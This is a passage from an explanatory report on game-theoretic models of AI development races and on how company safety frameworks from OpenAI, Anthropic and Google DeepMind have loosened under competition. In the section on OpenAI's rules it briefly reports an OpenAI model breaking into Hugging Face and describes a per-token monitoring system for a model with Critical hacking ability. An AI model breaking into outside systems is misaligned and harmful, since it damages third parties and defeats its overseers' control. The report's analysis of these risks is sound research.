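The best team always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it to a race between two states for a military technology. A state whose score is ahead by some amount wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a lottery. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the original model returns. Between evenly matched states, competitive pressure is m/4, so it rises in proportion to decisiveness.

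Whether secrecy is safer depends on how much luck matters. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. If luck matters a good deal, the leader in a close race gains little by cutting corners, and both sides become more careful. With no luck at all, the original formulas give almost identical risks for these values, about 49.5% each. It remains at least as safe as private knowledge for no state to know even its own strength, but no government can choose that.

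Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the missile and space races. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that America was far behind. America built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In the space race, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed that America was a close second, and America launched its first satellite within four months. These cases fit the idea that a state hurries if it privately believes it is behind or if public information shows that the race is close. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a state can build faster without taking fewer precautions.

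The theory has mixed implications for AI companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one, as most frontier models do. Public tests and rankings also show roughly where each company stands, though not what it has yet to release. More openness about unreleased models might calm a company that wrongly thinks it is behind, or alarm one that wrongly thinks it is safely ahead. Publishing the research itself would have a different effect in Gan's model, where if every company published its findings about capability at once, none could get ahead and the race would end.

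In a 2023 draft of the same paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk. With two states that know neither side's capabilities, no luck, µ = 1.5 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 25% if only the winner's precautions count and 62.5% if both sides' precautions count equally. In the second case, each state gets only half the benefit of its own caution but loses just as much speed. An AI race in which models can do serious damage during development or testing is closer to the case where both sides' precautions count.

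### Cheaper computing

Teams in these races start with a fixed capability, but real developers buy much of theirs in the form of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether a government or chip supplier could make a race safer by changing the price. Each developer in their model divides its compute between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

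safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute. θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both of its compute budgets. Its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29% if θ is 2 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. When identical developers compete, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here. A general tax on chips could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, which nobody has measured well for dangerous systems.

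In the model, subsidising only the more careful developer often fails to make the race safer. A moderate subsidy, such as half-price compute, can lead the less careful rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to offset the added danger. If "careful" means believing that a disaster would be very harmful, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer, which then has less need to cut corners, while its rival stays fairly cautious anyway.

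It is more reliable to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is much harder than its rivals think it is, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. A subsidy large enough to put everyone else out of contention also works, because the favoured developer can then win easily while spending heavily on safety, as long as it has no other reason to hurry. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by computing equilibria for many sets of parameter values, so there may be exceptions among the values they did not try.

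### What holds across the models

The most consistent finding is that a race is more dangerous when a small advantage is more likely to decide it. A small advantage is more likely to be decisive when µ is low in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when m is high in Emery-Xu and colleagues' and when α is high in Polborn's. The proof is weakest for races with public knowledge and luck, where Emery-Xu and colleagues showed only that a race with no luck is more dangerous than a pure lottery. Developers are also more careful when they have less to lose from a rival's victory or less to gain from their own. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, similarly finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

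Extra competitors, openness and cheaper compute can each raise or lower the risk, depending on the assumptions. A policy that relies on one of these effects needs evidence about the actual race, such as whether losers can cause disasters and how much research success depends on luck.

In the original model, a safe design that sacrificed less speed would also reduce the danger. Suppose that complete safety lowered a team's score by half a point instead of one, which has the same effect as doubling µ from 1.5 to 3. With two teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 25% to zero if nobody knew any team's capability, from 50% to 15% with private knowledge, and from 52% to 30% with public knowledge. Halving enmity instead would give zero, 33% and 30% in the same three cases. In this model, halving the alignment tax reduces the danger at least as much as halving enmity, and it doesn't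 require rivals to trust each other.

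## Races in which rivals respond to each other and share the danger

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, real companies can react to each other. If Alder slows down, Birch may slow down too or try to overtake, and Alder can then respond. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled such a race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They found that two companies that care only about profit will sometimes hold back without any law or contract, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. Their race also has no finishing line, so it covers the claim about persistence as well as the claim about order.

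### A speed limit set by safety research

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research, which neither company controls, raises a safety threshold at a steady speed g, which is slower than racing. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company, the leader, is above the threshold. The hazard is the chance per year of a disaster. It may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold, but it doesn't depend on the other company's position.

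A company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both companies always race. In the second, which they call pacing, companies that are both at the threshold move up with it at speed g. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader waits unless it would lose too much by waiting.

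The simplest case is a constant hazard λ at any distance above the threshold. Suppose that Alder and Birch are level at the threshold. If they race together, their profits grow by α − β a year, but each year they run a risk λ of losing everything. If they pace together, there is no danger, but profits grow by only g(α − β). With future profits discounted at a rate r, the two choices are worth these multiples of a year's current profit:

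racing together = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing together = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by going slower. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 4% a year, they give up two percentage points of growth a year, so pacing is better for both once the hazard reaches 2% a year.

Below that line, the companies cannot sustain joint pacing, because each would earn more by racing, whatever the other did. A hazard this low for the companies can still be serious for everyone else. At 1.9% a year, both companies would race, and the chance of disaster within 20 years would be 32%. The model counts a disaster only as lost profit, so companies that also cared about the people harmed would start pacing at a lower hazard.

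Alder and Birch may still race above the line. Let α be 10%, β 6%, r 10% and the hazard 3%. Pacing together is then worth 12.5 years of current profit, and racing together is worth 11.1. But Alder can't get the 12.5 by itself. If Birch is going to race regardless, it will carry the frontier above the threshold, and Alder's restraint won't reduce the danger. Pacing forever against a racing Birch is worth only 7.1 to Alder, less than the 11.1 from racing, so Alder races too. The same reasoning applies to Birch. The companies are therefore in a trust dilemma with two equilibria, a good one in which both pace and a bad one in which both race.

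Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 5% here. This higher cutoff comes from races in which one company is ahead. If Alder leads, the danger depends on Alder alone, so it can keep both companies safe by staying at the threshold until Birch catches up. Waiting costs Alder five points of profit growth a year. When the hazard is above 5%, the period of safety is worth that cost even if Birch never slows down.

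With these figures, only racing lasts in the model when the hazard is below 2%, either racing or pacing can last when it is between 2% and 5%, and only pacing lasts when it is above 5%.

Faster safety research lowers both borders, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the borders would fall to 1% and 2.5%. A safer design that was quicker to prepare would have the same effect. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience does too when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because companies that value the distant future care more about the greater dangers of a long race. But in that case, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research nearly keeps up with full-speed development, because the racers rise above the threshold so slowly that they are in little danger for a long time.

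Restraint is harder when it starts late. If Alder and Birch are already above the threshold, they have to stop and wait for safety research, and the models they have already built remain dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard of 3%, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research can catch up within about 2.6 years, and at 4%, within about 4.5 years. Otherwise, both keep racing.

Between the two borders, a simple threat can sustain pacing. Each company paces as long as the other does, and races permanently after any breach. The threat works because a company that breaks the arrangement gets, at best, a race that is worth less to it than pacing. But if profits grow fast enough, both companies can earn more by taking turns advancing into the danger zone than by pacing. A government that relied on companies to restrain themselves could get that arrangement instead.

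### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

The threat works only if the other company notices the breach. Companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay of L years before a new capability becomes public. Suppose Alder and Birch are pacing and Alder secretly starts to race. Birch finds out L years later and races too, but by then Alder is ahead by (1 − g)L. Since both now go at full speed, Birch never closes the gap, and Alder earns more for as long as no disaster happens.

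The table uses the same growth and discount rates as before. Values are in years of current profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Racing together | Pacing together | What can last if rivals see everything | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Only racing | Pacing never lasts |
| 2.5% | 11.8 | 12.5 | Either | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Either | 4.8 years |
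| 4% | 10.0 | 12.5 | Either | 12.5 years |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | Only pacing | Any delay |

Secrecy does the most damage just above the lower border, where pacing is only slightly better than racing and a small secret lead is enough to make racing the better choice. The delays seem long because the example assumes slow growth. If the same percentages applied to each month instead of each year, a hazard of 3% would allow a delay of 4.8 months.

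A company may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased models, as long as its rival does the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that evaluators such as METR could work inside the companies and report on their progress.

The table leaves out two effects because the model assumes that a hidden capability earns nothing and endangers nobody until release. In reality, a company can use a hidden capability to build its next AI system, which makes its secret lead larger and cheating more tempting. A hidden capability can also cause a disaster before release, which would make cheating less attractive to a company that expected to lose everything too.

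According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement between two countries lasts only while each still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. As that time shrinks, the countries need closer monitoring to deter cheating. This can become more than they are willing to accept even before the weaker country has caught up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a harsher race, in which a company that stops can never start again. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the hazard equals the extra profit growth from going on alone. For example, if that growth starts at 10% a year and falls by a percentage point each year, while the hazard starts at zero and rises by a point each year, the companies stop within five years. Neither is afraid to stop then, because it knows that its rival would see the stop and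 have no reason to continue alone.

If news of a stop travels slowly enough, that reassurance disappears, and both companies may race until disaster strikes. Two rational companies also race to disaster if each strongly suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop. With moderate suspicion, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each company loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and so prefers to stop second. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

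### When a shared disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to race. Two states compete to deploy AGI, which is worth V to whichever deploys it first. Deployment costs I. The AGI is aligned with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

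deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state prefers to be first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that the AGI is worth $300 billion and costs $80 billion to deploy, with an 80% chance of being aligned, and that a disaster would cost each state $2 trillion. Deploying first has an expected value of −$240 billion, and coming second −$400 billion. Each state therefore tries to be first, though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. In this example it runs from $100 billion to $600 billion. If the disaster were twice as costly, the region would extend to $1.1 trillion, because a larger disaster lowers the expected value of deploying without reducing the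 advantage of being first.

Fear of disaster gives a state a further reason to hurry if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it believes that its own AGI would be aligned with 80% probability and its rival's with 70%, coming second has an expected value of −$600 billion. Deploying first is then better than coming second even if the AGI is worth nothing, because it prevents the other state from deploying something more dangerous.

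The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, its rival will deploy anyway, because the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Tan points out that nuclear deterrence worked differently. A state that held its fire could expect to survive, so the full harm of a nuclear war counted against striking first.

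Changing this assumption makes the size of the disaster matter to the decision again. Suppose that if one state waits, there is a chance q that the other waits too and neither loses anything. With the original figures, waiting has an expected cost of $400 billion × (1 − q), compared with $240 billion for deploying, so waiting is better if q is above 40%. If the disaster were twice as costly, q would only have to exceed 20%. A larger disaster therefore makes waiting easier to justify whenever there is some chance that the other state will wait too. Tan's result is the special case in which q is zero.

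When Birch was sure to race, Alder faced much the same choice and raced too. The two models differ mainly in whether a rival can see restraint and would respond to it. Tan's assumption suits a final decision to deploy something that would end the contest at once, but it suits years of gradual development less well, because each company then has many chances to see what the other does.

The models also make different predictions about a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan expects a warning shot to change little unless governments respond by changing the rewards for winning or the penalties for unsafe deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident could convince both companies that the hazard was above the border and so make pacing possible. If competitors slowed down together after an accident, without any new law, that would be evidence against Tan's assumption.

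*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models states that choose whether to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If losing control of the AI would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. If it would be less bad, the result may be a trust dilemma or a race. When the winner gains less over the loser, pausing becomes worthwhile at a lower severity of losing control. In a fourth outcome, the stronger state pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the weaker one races to exploit the pause. The stronger state's caution can therefore be rational and still leave the world exposed to the risk from the weaker state's racing.

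### How much of the push comes from the prize?

Gan divided the pressure to race into parts, using a model in which three companies each decide once how much of their compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three, and a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. As in the model of sharing compute, Gan assumed that development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

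Suppose one of the three companies considers finishing a month later. The delay would lower its expected payoff by 0.25% because the profits would arrive later, and by another 2.5% because its rivals would become more likely to win the prize. It would also reduce the danger, but only the third that comes from that company. The delay is therefore worthwhile to the company only if the same delay by all three would cut the total hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. If a rule delayed all three together, none would fall behind and each would benefit from the full reduction in danger, so a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

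Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 therefore come from what is lost by waiting, 0.5 from each company ignoring the danger it adds for the others, and 7.5 from the contest. The table shows the results when Gan removes one or both of the last two parts.

| What influences the companies | Compute spent on capability research | Months to the endpoint | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest, and ignoring danger to others | 50% | 18 | 75% |
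| The contest only | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Ignoring danger to others only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Ending the contest alone removes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. But if the companies first take into account all the danger they cause, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest and the companies' disregard for the danger to others make each other worse, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. Gan's average of the two figures is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and ignoring the danger to others becomes the larger cause.

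Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half of their compute on capability research. The 7.5 points therefore include everything that the other two parts leave unexplained, and don't measure how much real companies want to win. If a company races because its managers think the danger is small, that appears in the model as desire for the prize. The explanation also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or if the race takes less than about 13 months, because then no strength of contest makes the companies choose to spend half.

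A company that holds back alone can reduce the danger only to a limited extent. If it cut its capability research to the level that a common rule would set for all three companies, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies committed to safety controls and audits but not to a limit on speed. In the model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much by going faster. It could still make the race safer by increasing safety work. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would also raise capability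 research from 50% to 75%. With safety research at 25% and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

A fall of 21 points would be a large benefit from an agreement that does not limit speed, and the real benefit may be larger. The companies in Gan's model use 25% of their compute for safety research and 75% for capability research, which leaves none for customers. They do this because the model leaves out revenue from customers. A real company would have to keep serving its customers, so it could not speed up as much. The model does not cover how much the Accord's audits will increase safety work.

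Gan also concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down would not last, because each company would gain by breaking it. This is partly because the companies in Gan's model choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish a broken promise by racing, so some promises last. Gan's conclusion is more convincing for promises that rivals cannot check.

### An experiment with an invented race

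These models assume that companies correctly calculate what is best for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. It paired participants recruited online, with each person playing a company. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them a step and a half and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe.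 With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafely half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Different groups played with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows the points a player could expect if both players always made the same kind of move, and what people did.

| Maximum risk | Points if both always play safe | Points if both always play unsafe | Unsafe moves by participants |
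|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and expected a person's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe moves. Neither prediction came true. They added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted.

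That group did play less safely, but it also played at a different time and had a different make-up. South Africans were 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the remaining differences between the three groups could have been due to chance.

One possible reason a 90% risk did not make people more careful is that a player needs only a small lead to win. Against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. The game therefore rewards going slightly faster than the other player, and if both players try to do that, they can end up making many unsafe moves.

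Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to answer an unsafe move with another. A player's odds of making an unsafe move were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high after the other player had made one, depending on which other factors the analysis included. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference could have been due to chance.

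The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, after a round in which both players had played safe, each step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe move. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out how the player had opened the game. By contrast, after making an unsafe move themselves, players who were further ahead played slightly less safely. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since each move depends on everything that happened before it.

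The experiment makes it plausible that companies copy each other's risk-taking. Participants had little reason to fear the other player's unsafe moves except that they might lose the race, yet many still seem to have responded with unsafe moves of their own. But every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much competition adds to the risks people would take without one. The participants also made quick decisions for a few pounds, whereas a company has years to decide, a reputation to protect, and lawyers and directors who may object.

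The larger gap is that the setback hit only the winner. In a real AI catastrophe, a company could lose everything because of its rival's mistake. Fudenberg and Koh's case for pacing and Tan's case for racing both start from that possibility. To test them, researchers would have to make one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings and vary how long each player's moves stayed hidden. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a higher shared risk should make pairs more careful, especially when they can see each other's moves quickly. If Tan's assumption describes people better, the higher risk should make no difference.

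## How company safety rules hold up under competition

In the race models, companies choose how careful to be as they go along, but real frontier developers have also made promises in advance. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases models above given levels of danger. Most of these rules are voluntary. Rules that applied regardless of what rivals did would stop competition from weakening precautions, but several companies have written in exceptions that apply if a rival is less careful.

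### From a danger threshold to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. The company tests its models for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). If a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, its ability is rated High, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model could open up new routes, its ability is rated Critical, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model. An internal committee recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

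OpenAI applied these rules to a model called Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

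OpenAI had meanwhile introduced a monitoring system that checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra compute at about 20%. At that rate, a training run that took ten weeks would take twelve on the same chips.

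The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities. A threshold doesn't help if the developer doesn't notice that a model is dangerous.

Even a correct rating leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the rules on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company's leaders to reject the committee's advice. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

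### Exceptions for a less careful rival

If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and judge that this change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who saw a race to the bottom. The conditions do not allow OpenAI to simply match a careless rival's safeguards, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

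Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were stricter. They let Anthropic deploy a model only if it was well below the danger thresholds or had the required safeguards in place. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. A commitment to pause backed these rules, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But a footnote from October 2024 already allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world anyway.

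Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay a model only in situations that depend on its competitors. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

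| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
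| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a competitor whose precautions are weak or unknown. This is the most dangerous case in most of the race models, and it may also be the most likely, because frontier developers are only months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover, but it does not promise to.

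If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it commits to publishing how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must also approve the decision, which otherwise rests with the chief executive and one other officer.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Under the framework, Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause, which requires a rival to release something dangerous first.

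The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) normally requires developers that sign it to bring in outside evaluators for their riskiest models. A developer may skip this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on sale before the code appeared in July 2025. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it is usually one of the developer's own. This makes it hard to use a rival's reckless release to justify skipping outside evaluation. The rule is weaker when the reference is an older model, which may not have passed the full assessment.

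California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and justify any major change. But each company writes its own framework, so a company can include an exception based on what rivals do and still obey the law. OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the California and EU rules, and continues to revise its voluntary framework.

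### How strict rules can loosen together

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each test new models for 12 weeks. Both would like everyone to test for 12 weeks, but neither wants to lose sales by testing for longer than the other. Each therefore has a rule that it will test for at least as long as its rival appears to. Some testing happens out of sight, so each company underestimates the other's testing by two weeks. They take turns reviewing their policies.

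| Review | What the company believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder thinks Birch tests for 10 weeks | Alder cuts from 12 weeks to 10 |
| 2 | Birch thinks Alder tests for 8 weeks | Birch cuts from 12 weeks to 8 |
| 3 | Alder thinks Birch tests for 6 weeks | Alder cuts from 10 weeks to 6 |
| 4 | Birch thinks Alder tests for 4 weeks | Birch cuts from 8 weeks to 4 |
| 5 | Alder thinks Birch tests for 2 weeks | Alder cuts from 6 weeks to 2 |

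At the next review, Birch stops testing altogether. Neither company has broken its rule or wanted this result. They were in a trust dilemma, and each wrongly concluded that the other had already cut corners.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's can stop this slide if the margin is large enough. If Alder had to test two weeks longer than it believed Birch did, it would stay at 12 weeks. With a margin of one week, Alder would cut to 11 and Birch would then cut to 10, so the slide would slow but not stop. Letting outsiders confirm how long each company really tests would also stop the slide, and wouldn't require either company to be more careful than the other.

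A third company can cause the same problem without any misunderstanding. If Cedar openly sells a comparable model after three weeks of testing, a two-week margin lets Alder and Birch cut their own testing to five weeks. If Cedar then goes out of business, Alder and Birch can both stay at five weeks, because each sees the other testing for five weeks and neither company's rule requires a return to 12. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help, but only after those competitors had become careful.

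The harm from these cuts depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever model provides it, so Alder's safeguards achieve less once Cedar's model gives that help freely. But a misaligned model is dangerous in itself. If Alder and Birch each let the yearly chance of a disaster caused by their own model rise from 1% to 5%, the total risk rises by nearly eight percentage points, whatever Cedar does. An exception for careless rivals therefore makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment.

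### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic said the 2026 revision of its safety rules reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about slowing down alone.

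Competition doesn't seem to have been the only reason Anthropic dropped its promise. The person who led the drafting wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had pushed for the change for about a year, and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The old footnote also suggests other motives, because it already covered careless rivals, so Anthropic did not have to drop the promise to deal with them. Dropping it also gave the company more freedom to compete with rivals that were careful but fast, and released it from detailed requirements it had come to think were badly designed.

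Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore loosened its rule because of what it expected rivals to do, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to confirm that the risks have changed before loosening its rules. Expectations are harder to check than a rival's release, and two companies can each loosen their rules because they expect the other to do so.

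In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some then dismissed all such promises by AI companies. If rivals do the same, they have less reason to be careful in the hope that others will be too.

Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions are harder to explain by competition. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard for dangerous models did not need to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal the models and that the main danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards. This revision reflected a changed view of the risk, but it came eight days before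 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard. A release date can push a company to relax a rule even when no rival is about to overtake it.

### Shorter tests and late reports

The best-documented case of a rushed test is OpenAI's GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* that the company had squeezed its main safety tests into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

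The timing here does suggest rivalry, since Google's annual developer conference began the day after the launch. The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) reported that executives wanted to launch before the conference to draw attention away from Google. It also reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. This evidence comes largely from unnamed people, but it includes a competitive motive for the launch date and a problem that OpenAI might have caught with more time.

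In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers now had days to examine new models, in some cases less than a week. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. In a framework update four days later, it gave a similar reason, that models now improve more often and sometimes without a major new training run. Both explanations can be true. Automated tests can repeat known checks quickly, but they don't give a human expert time to find an unexpected fault. One way to tell the explanations apart would be to check whether testers who got more time kept finding serious problems after the release date.

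Missing or late safety reports are weaker evidence that competition weakens company safety rules. OpenAI was criticized for releasing GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without its usual safety report, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* noted. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and its framework promises reports only for frontier releases. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the first version experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August.

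A company might publish a report late because it rushed the launch, assigned too few people to write it, or defined "frontier" or "experimental" in a way that suited the company. All of these could happen without a rival. If rivalry was the main cause, the longest delays should come when a competitor had just launched a strong model or was about to. Comparing many releases could test this.

### What Anthropic reported about its own acceleration

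Anthropic's new policy replaces some of its old fixed safeguards with regular risk reports, which are useful only if they are accurate. METR's November 2026 review of the August report found that it understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating.

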